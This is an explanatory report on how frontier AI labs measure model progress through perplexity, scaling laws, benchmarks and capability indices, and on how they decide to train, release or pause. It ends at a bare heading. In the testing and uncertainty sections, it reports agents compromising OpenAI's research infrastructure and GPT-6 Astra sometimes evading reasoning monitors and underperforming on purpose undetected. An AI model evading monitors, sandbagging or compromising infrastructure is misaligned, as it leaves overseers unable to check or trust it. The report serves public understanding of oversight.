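# How frontier AI labs measure progress and decide what to build, release or hold back

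## How a frontier model is built and where the decisions fall

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These labs build a new model in roughly the same order: small experiments, one very large training run, further training that teaches the model to reason and act, safety tests, use inside the company, and release. The stages overlap, and labs often test a model while still training it.

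People at the lab make five decisions along the way: which research ideas to test, whether to commit to a large training run, whether to let their own staff use the model, whether and to whom to release it, and whether to stop. The large run and the release are the hardest to reverse. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI still made these decisions, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how much of its other research work AI had taken on.

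A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or pieces of code. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Compute is the computing power labs need to train models, test them and run them for customers. A chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Software around the model passes its commands to the tools and returns the results, and the model then chooses its next step.

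### From small experiments to a large run

The early stages are easiest to follow in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model that the company trained from scratch. The report describes training in detail that the leading labs mostly do not publish. The model was not at the very frontier, and Microsoft compares it with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

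Researchers have more ideas than they can test at full size, such as a different network layout, a new data source or a change to the training recipe. So they try them on small models first. Microsoft's team trains each candidate design as a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size. The full-size model has about a trillion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token. The smallest model in the ladder uses 365 million per token, about a hundredth as many.

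To compare a new design with the current one, the team uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts how error falls as compute grows. Microsoft's has the form

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held out of training. C is the compute used, A and α set how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. Suppose a new design reaches a certain loss with compute C′. The team uses the curve to find how much compute the current design would need to reach the same loss, then divides that amount by C′. A result of 1.3 means the current design would need 30% more compute. The team repeats the calculation at several sizes before adopting a change, and the improved design becomes the baseline for the next round.

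These decisions can be close. One alternative layout scored 1.03, a 3% gain for the same number of calculations. But it ran less efficiently on Microsoft's chips, and its score dropped to 0.82 when the team counted training time instead of calculations, so Microsoft kept its existing layout.

The choice of ideas to test is the easiest of the five decisions to reverse, since a bad pick wastes a few small runs. Overlooking a good idea may do a lab more harm, and the lab may not find out for a long time. In an essay on measuring progress, OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the field has a long history of missing simple insights for years.

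For the large run, called pretraining, the team fixes the design and trains one model at full size. Microsoft used about 8,000 chips and 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers, then another 3.55 trillion tokens in a phase that emphasised science, mathematics and code. Leading labs use more hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

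Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can solve problems but makes a poor product. OpenAI warned in an October 2024 explainer that a base model may produce inappropriate content and is hard to control without further training.

A lab can halt a large training run partway through, but it cannot recover the time or money already spent. It also has to choose the model's size before training, based on how it expects people to use the model, and cannot easily change the size afterwards. Microsoft wanted a relatively compact model that could serve heavy use, so it trained on roughly 860 tokens for each active parameter, compared with 100 to 200 in most of its design experiments.

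### Teaching the base model to reason and act

The next stage is reinforcement learning. A program or a person scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, but labs rely on human preferences for helpfulness, tone and the refusal of harmful requests. Microsoft trained three specialist models from its base model (one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, one for helpfulness and safety) and combined them into a single model.

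Researchers differ over how much this stage adds. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training draws them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on what comes after pretraining. It found that in the year before its publication, gains came increasingly from later training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. The two views overlap, because the chief scientist acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases ability in a way that his preferred measure, the base model's prediction error, does not capture. A lab looking for dangerous abilities therefore has to test a model both before and after later training, since a base model may hold abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, and later training may bring out more than anyone expected.

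### Testing, internal use and release

Anthropic documented the second half of the path well for Claude Mythos Preview, which it finished in early 2026, in the model's system card. A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's test results and, often, its reasons for releasing the model. Anthropic took snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview at several points in training. It also kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons.

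Anthropic decided on internal use well before any launch. Early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities, and Anthropic was concerned that the model might damage the company's systems. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours for an alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

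Internal use of a model can have lasting effects before its release. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a workshop with lab researchers and outside experts, that companies often use new models to speed up their own AI research before the public can try them. Such a model is easy to switch off, but what it has already done is harder to undo, because the code it wrote may be running elsewhere and its work may have gone into the next model. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. The company has since added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT‑6 Astra.

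A lab can limit who gets a model, what the model will do for them, and when they get it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help, so it gave the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. The company notes that its safety policy did not require this restriction, which was therefore a judgement. Anthropic then released a later model as Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks, and as Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra to selected organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users some days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

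The form of release determines how much a lab can take back. While the model runs on servers the lab controls, the lab can tighten a filter or cut off a customer, although it cannot recover what that customer already has. If the lab publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model where the lab cannot monitor it, and removing the safeguards becomes easier.

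### Stopping

A lab can stop at any point on this path, for a few days or for good. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.

A second reason for caution came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the level of hacking ability its safety framework labels Critical. It moved work on the model into more secure environments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described both events as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training, and no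 longer mainly at the end. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

A pause of this kind is easy to end and stops less work than the word "pause" suggests. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, Astra-class models used 59% less computing power in the reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI analysed, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. A lab that pauses mainly loses time, and how much that matters depends on what its competitors do in the meantime.

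### What the labs do not know when they decide

Labs make these decisions under several kinds of uncertainty, and evidence that reduces one may not reduce the others. The clearest example is that a scaling law helps predict a larger model's error but not which abilities it will have. OpenAI had been posing open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year when an upgrade to a stronger model suddenly brought one groundbreaking result after another. The company's chief scientist writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity, the lab's measure of prediction error.

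Whether a research idea will work at scale is a narrower question that labs can test by experiment. Microsoft AI found that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as the compute budget grows, so an improvement that looks large in the smallest test runs may be small in the full run. Testing at more scales reduces this risk but uses more compute.

Safeguards are harder to verify, because a test can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none remains. OpenAI relies in part on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down. When its researchers pushed GPT‑6 Astra to evade these monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on purpose without being detected. The same model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary alignment tests, so a lab can have a better-behaved model and still be less able to check on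 it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The decision to stop is the one most affected by what rivals will do. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing what happens when one developer pauses and the others continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

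Labs also face financial uncertainty before a large training run, because building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years and they have to commit to buying compute before they know what their revenue will be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an extreme example in remarks reported by Fortune (2026). He said that if the company bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute because it expected its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, and revenue then came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A lab that buys too little compute, however, may not have enough chips for the run it wants.

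### Where the evidence comes from

The public record of these decisions consists of lab leaders' essays and interviews, system cards, company reports on research and security, and reviews by outsiders, including academic panels and groups such as METR that test models directly. Everything except the outside reviews comes from the labs, which choose what to measure and publish and have commercial reasons to present their models as capable and their safeguards as sound. Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", so readers often cannot tell what a lab has left out.

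## Perplexity as a measure of the base model

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Labs use it mainly to judge the base model, the product of pretraining. To measure it, a lab runs the model token by token over text it has not trained on and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The test needs no exam questions or human graders. OpenAI has used perplexity for years as its main measure of progress in pretraining. When the company published its scores in November 2026, researchers began to argue about how much they could infer about intelligence from a prediction score.

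### How the score works

For a text of N tokens, the cross-entropy loss L is

L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, p₂ the probability it gave the second after reading the first, and so on to the end of the text. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are two names for the same number.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693, 0.223 and 2.303. Their average, 0.831, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^0.831, or about 2.30. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The last token accounts for more than two-thirds of the loss. If a better model gave that token a probability of 0.2 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would fall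 to 0.658.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the textbook author Sebastian Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's published figures as natural logarithms, the usual convention. A log-perplexity of 0.99 is then a perplexity of 2.69, and 0.76 is 2.14. At 0.99 a model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (taking the geometric average), and at 0.76 about 47%. This difference compounds with every token, so over a function of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the exact text about ten billion times as much probability as the model at 0.99.

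Prediction is also a form of compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a coding program can use that prediction to store the token in about −log₂ p bits. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token can shrink a file of 1,000 tokens, at 4 bytes each, from 4,000 bytes to about 179. A model with a loss of 0.76 can shrink it to about 137. These sizes exclude the model, which the reader also needs to unpack the file. This is why OpenAI's researchers call a base model a "compressor".

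Perplexity is a useful measure only on held-out data, because a model that had seen the test text could score well from memory. Keeping public text out of the training data is difficult, because web pages get copied and quoted. OpenAI instead tests on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is less likely to turn up in text from the web, and a fixed snapshot lets the company compare models from different years on the same material.

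OpenAI's chief scientist gives a more practical reason for the choice, which is that his colleagues rely on this number most. He also concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity on many kinds of text, because a good score on one kind may not carry over to another. OpenAI's figures are direct evidence of how well its models predict one company's software, and any conclusions about law, biology or conversation are inferences from that.

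### The figures OpenAI published

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the scores on 22 November 2026 in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Labs usually keep such numbers secret because they show competitors how good a company's data and methods are. Pachocki accepts that cost and argues that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighs it. His chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. He links several levels of loss to abilities that appeared at them (all figures are approximate):

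| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | A run of groundbreaking results |
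| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki traces the pattern to earlier models, which set records for predicting older datasets. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. He values loss partly because it stays useful longer than other tests. Most modern benchmarks would be meaningless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's day, but researchers can still measure how well a model predicts text.

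Progress along the curve was uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, was the exception in that period. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra.

A limited supply of chips is a plausible explanation for the flat stretch. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the last. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10²⁷ calculations. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that such a run needed at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all purposes. Researchers had also found ways to improve models after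 pretraining that took less compute, so OpenAI may have had better uses for its chips than pretraining a much larger base model.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from more hardware and how much from better methods.

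Soon afterwards, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, a perplexity of about 2.27. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies' numbers are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's data, with permission, and its model divides text into tokens in the same way. By this measure, Microsoft's model is well ahead of GPT-4 but well behind the model that began solving open problems in mathematics.

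### Forecasting loss before a large run

A lab can use the scaling law L = A·C^(−α) + E to compare two designs, and also to forecast the loss of a model it has not yet trained. The first term is the reducible loss. The second term, E, is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training will teach a model which of two equally good names a programmer will give a variable.

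A lab can forecast its next model's loss fairly well and still be unsure of E, the floor on loss. If a lab runs three small experiments with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 1.100, 0.977 and 0.879, a curve with A = 0.6, α = 0.1 and E = 0.5 fits all three. For a run of a million units, 10,000 times the largest experiment, the curve gives a loss of about 0.65. If the lab had instead measured the third loss as 0.881, an error of 0.002, the forecast would rise to about 0.67, but the estimate of E would rise more than twice as much, from 0.50 to 0.54.

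According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, the team accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code.

Managers can use such a forecast to weigh the gain from a larger run against its cost before they commit to it. In the example above, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, so another tenfold increase would lower the loss from 0.65 to about 0.62. Engineers can also compare the actual loss with the forecast during training. A loss that drifts above the curve suggests a fault in the data or the code.

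The forecast holds only while the training recipe stays the same, because better data or a better design moves the whole curve. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier, and anyone who estimated their abilities from compute alone, using an old curve, would have guessed too low. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods as well as increases in scale.

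### Why a loss forecast does not predict abilities

A lab deciding whether to train or release a model wants to know what the model will be able to do. The GPT-4 team also successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of short programming problems, by extrapolating from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. The method didn't work for some other tasks. On one multiple-choice test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

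In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues had called such surprises emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' results. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero in arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

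*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, a ten-token answer may count only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time then gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit on the arithmetic tasks, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

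This explains a good deal, but its practical use to a lab is limited. A mathematical proof with one wrong step fails, and so does a cyberattack that stops halfway, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Partial credit would give earlier warning only if somebody had already chosen the task, built a test that gives partial credit and run it on smaller models, which nobody can do for an ability that nobody has thought of. Multiple-choice results are also hard to predict from the loss, because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers offered, while the loss records only the probability of the right one.

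Some evidence also favours loss as a guide. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them at many points during training. On school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the models did little better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then they improved. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's numbers because it comes from different text and tokens. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, and the threshold remained when the researchers switched to smoother scoring. Within one family of models, loss predicted ability better than size did, although the researchers found the threshold by testing models that had already crossed it.

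Pachocki makes no stronger claim than this. A lab that forecasts a loss of 0.70 for its next model knows the model will be unlike earlier ones but has little idea what it will be able to do.

### Testing Pachocki's argument

Pachocki's case depends on the idea that predicting well requires understanding. To predict the code beneath the comment "list customers by date of last order", a model has to connect an English instruction with the structure of a database. The GPT-4.5 team reasoned similarly. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how they came to see pretraining as compression. In their view, a model that predicts unfamiliar data well has learned some of its structure, which is why a small improvement in loss can bring a large change in behaviour. They preferred loss to task benchmarks for that reason.

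In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Google DeepMind researchers Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can have near-perfect perplexity on a string and still copy it wrongly. They proved that if a model of a common type copies some very long string of 0s and 1s with full confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. For example, as a row of 0s and an otherwise identical row ending in a 1 get longer, the model's outputs for the two become almost the same, and it writes a 0 in place of the final 1. Log-perplexity barely rises because it averages the penalty for that one bad token over thousands of good ones. The researchers observed the effect in a small model they trained themselves and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

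Their second result concerns confidence. Consider a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

−a·ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a)·ln γ

A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence scores 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence gets more answers right but scores 0.93, which is worse, because the formula adds a large penalty for confident wrong answers.

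The paper appeared ten months before Pachocki's essay and does not refute it. Its proofs concern artificial strings and simplified predictors, whereas OpenAI is comparing successive base models on ordinary code. But its point about averaging also applies to OpenAI's comparison, because a rare ability can matter a great deal, in hacking for example, and hardly change the average loss. Suppose a model acquires a skill that affects one token in 10,000 and raises that token's probability from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by less than 0.0005, too little to see on OpenAI's chart.

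The published numbers are the biggest problem for Pachocki's view that later training draws out abilities the base model already has. He concedes that perplexity does not capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing. Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pressed this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the loss score does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

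Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on a capabilities index, a single score that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3, 0.876, but its index score is only 137. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

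The gap between loss and ability is even wider for GPT-5.2, which matched GPT-4 on loss but was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

Pachocki could reply with his view that the base models of 2023 already held much of what later training brought out, so their loss was a fair measure of their potential. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because nobody can observe a hidden ability until someone finds a way to elicit it. It would also make loss a poor warning of future abilities. If a loss of about 0.91 was enough for the abilities of GPT-5.2, OpenAI had that figure for almost three years, and nobody knew how to interpret it.

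Pachocki also argues from history, since new abilities arrived as loss fell. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation but questions whether lower loss was the cause, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. The model with a loss of 0.76 that produced the mathematical results differed from its predecessors in more than its loss. A proper test would give several base models with different losses the same later training and compare the results. Kaplan's comparison is roughly the reverse of this test. The models had similar losses but different later training, and their abilities differed greatly. This shows that later training matters a great deal, but not whether the breakthroughs in mathematics would have been possible on a base model with a loss of 0.90.

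Pachocki extrapolates from this history to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know how far that is from the floor. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about a quarter of the remaining reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the same step removes nearly two-thirds. He expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. That is plausible, since models learn the easy patterns first, leaving the hard ones for last. If he is right, equal drops in loss do not represent equal gains in ability, and a slowing curve would not be evidence that progress had slowed.

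In the essay, Pachocki says that after AI's results in mathematics, a similar rush of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. He expects progress on alignment and monitoring to be too slow to allow the full acceleration, and he wants labs to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. He acknowledges that the comparison with mathematics is weakened by deep learning's greater reliance on experiments. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but to confirm a new training method, a lab has to train models of several sizes with it, on chips that are already in demand. Discoveries could still come suddenly, particularly if researchers have overlooked simple ideas, but confirming them at full size would take longer.

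The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small test set is a limited problem by itself, because every model is tested on the same text and much of the luck cancels out when one compares them. A change in the training data could distort the curve more. Labs adjust the share of code in the training mix, according to Raschka. If OpenAI raised that share, its models would get better at predicting the company's software without improving equally at everything else.

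Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the trend is not entirely an artefact. The company measures loss on its own test data and also found that loss fell over time, with steep improvement in 2026. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored significantly higher on ability than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

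### The tokenizer problem

Comparing one lab's numbers with another's is harder, because log-perplexity is an average per token and labs use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat a common phrase in code as a single token, while another splits it into three. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text, but there are fewer of them. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, found that these differences systematically distort comparisons and proposed a correction.

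The usual remedy is to count bits per byte of the original text, which does not depend on how anyone divides it:

bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A log-perplexity of 0.76 is 1.10 bits per token. That is 0.27 bits per byte if the average token is 4 bytes long, but 0.31 if it is 3.5 bytes long, so a model with the shorter tokens compresses the text noticeably less well despite an identical score.

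The reverse case is more troubling, because shorter tokens can lower a model's score without improving its predictions. If one model scores 0.76 with 4-byte tokens, a second model that compresses the same text equally well with 3.5-byte tokens scores about 0.67. That is already past the range in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities.

The problem may affect OpenAI's chart. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected chart would then understate progress since GPT-4, and some of the flat stretch would come from the tokenizer change.

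Suleyman has suggested that labs report bits per byte for this reason. This would standardize the units, but labs would still be testing on different text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that readers can compare the shape of Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's, but not its height, because Anthropic uses its own data and units. A true comparison needs common test data, and Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data as a special case. Wider sharing is risky because a lab that gives its private code to a rival for testing can no longer be sure that the rival's next model has not trained on it.

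## Benchmarks, indices and task length as measures of ability

Labs measure loss on the base model, but customers, researchers and attackers use the finished one, so labs also give finished models tasks and count how many they complete. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks, such as exam questions, puzzles or bugs to fix in real software, with a scoring rule.

### Why a single benchmark wears out

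ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. In spring 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described the models of the day as almost completely incapable of solving these puzzles, which people can often solve in minutes. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% that May, according to Chollet and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had already launched a successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Frontier models scored below 1% on it at launch, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% eight months later.

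Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. A test that is too hard also fails to distinguish between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model.

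Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the skill it is meant to measure. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models were beating people at a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. This happens partly because labs can train models on any task a program can grade. The grading may also check less than the job requires. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives a model bugs from real software projects and runs automatic tests on its fixes. According to METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass.

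Replacing outdated tests keeps scores informative but makes models from different years harder to compare. A lab may find that no useful test covers both its 2023 and 2026 models.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

A capabilities index gets around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C and each test a difficulty D, on the same scale, and an S-shaped logistic curve connects them:

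expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases.

Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium test and a hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every test have a slope of 0.1.

| Test | Model A (ability 130) | Model B (ability 148) | Difficulty |
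|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | not taken; predicted 98% | 108 |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 134 |
| Hard | not taken; predicted 7% | 30% | 156 |

Only differences between the numbers matter, so we can set A's ability at any value, here 130. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α, where s is the score. A's 90% on the easy test puts A 22 points above it, so that test's difficulty is 108. A's 40% on the medium test puts A 4 points below it, so that test's difficulty is 134. B's 80% on the medium test puts B 14 points above it, at 148. B's 30% on the hard test puts B 8 points below it, so that test's difficulty is 156. The curve then predicts the two missing scores.

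Only the medium test connects A's results with B's. The example fits perfectly only because it has four scores and four unknowns. If A now took the hard test and scored 15%, no set of abilities and difficulties would match all five scores, and a computer would have to search for the set that came closest. It must also estimate each test's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model has to gain about 13 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on the original ARC-AGI test, but about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a machine-learning test of equal difficulty.

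The best-known public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should mean about as much at one end of the scale as at the other, but the zero point is arbitrary, so GPT-5's score being about 15% higher does not mean it is 15% more capable. A model's score can shift slightly when new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model.

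Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot describe a model fully. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. This matters when a lab is worried about one ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. It also computes separate indices for some fields, and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

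### What a lab gains from a private index

Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which supplied the index scores that Kaplan compared with loss. When the company released Claude Mythos Preview, the index covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data, and a lab can write harder ones as soon as it needs them. The lab can also score models that nobody outside has seen. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models.

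Outsiders cannot recompute scores on Anthropic's index. Relatively few models and tests link Anthropic's data with Epoch AI's, so scores on the two indices are not comparable. Even Anthropic had few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, and it names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic also divided its history into an earlier and a later period to see whether progress had sped up, and the later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the dividing date. A company may also track the skills it is trying to improve, in which case its index would rise faster than ability in general.

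Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests of AI research ability. METR reviewed the report but had seen only some of that evidence.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

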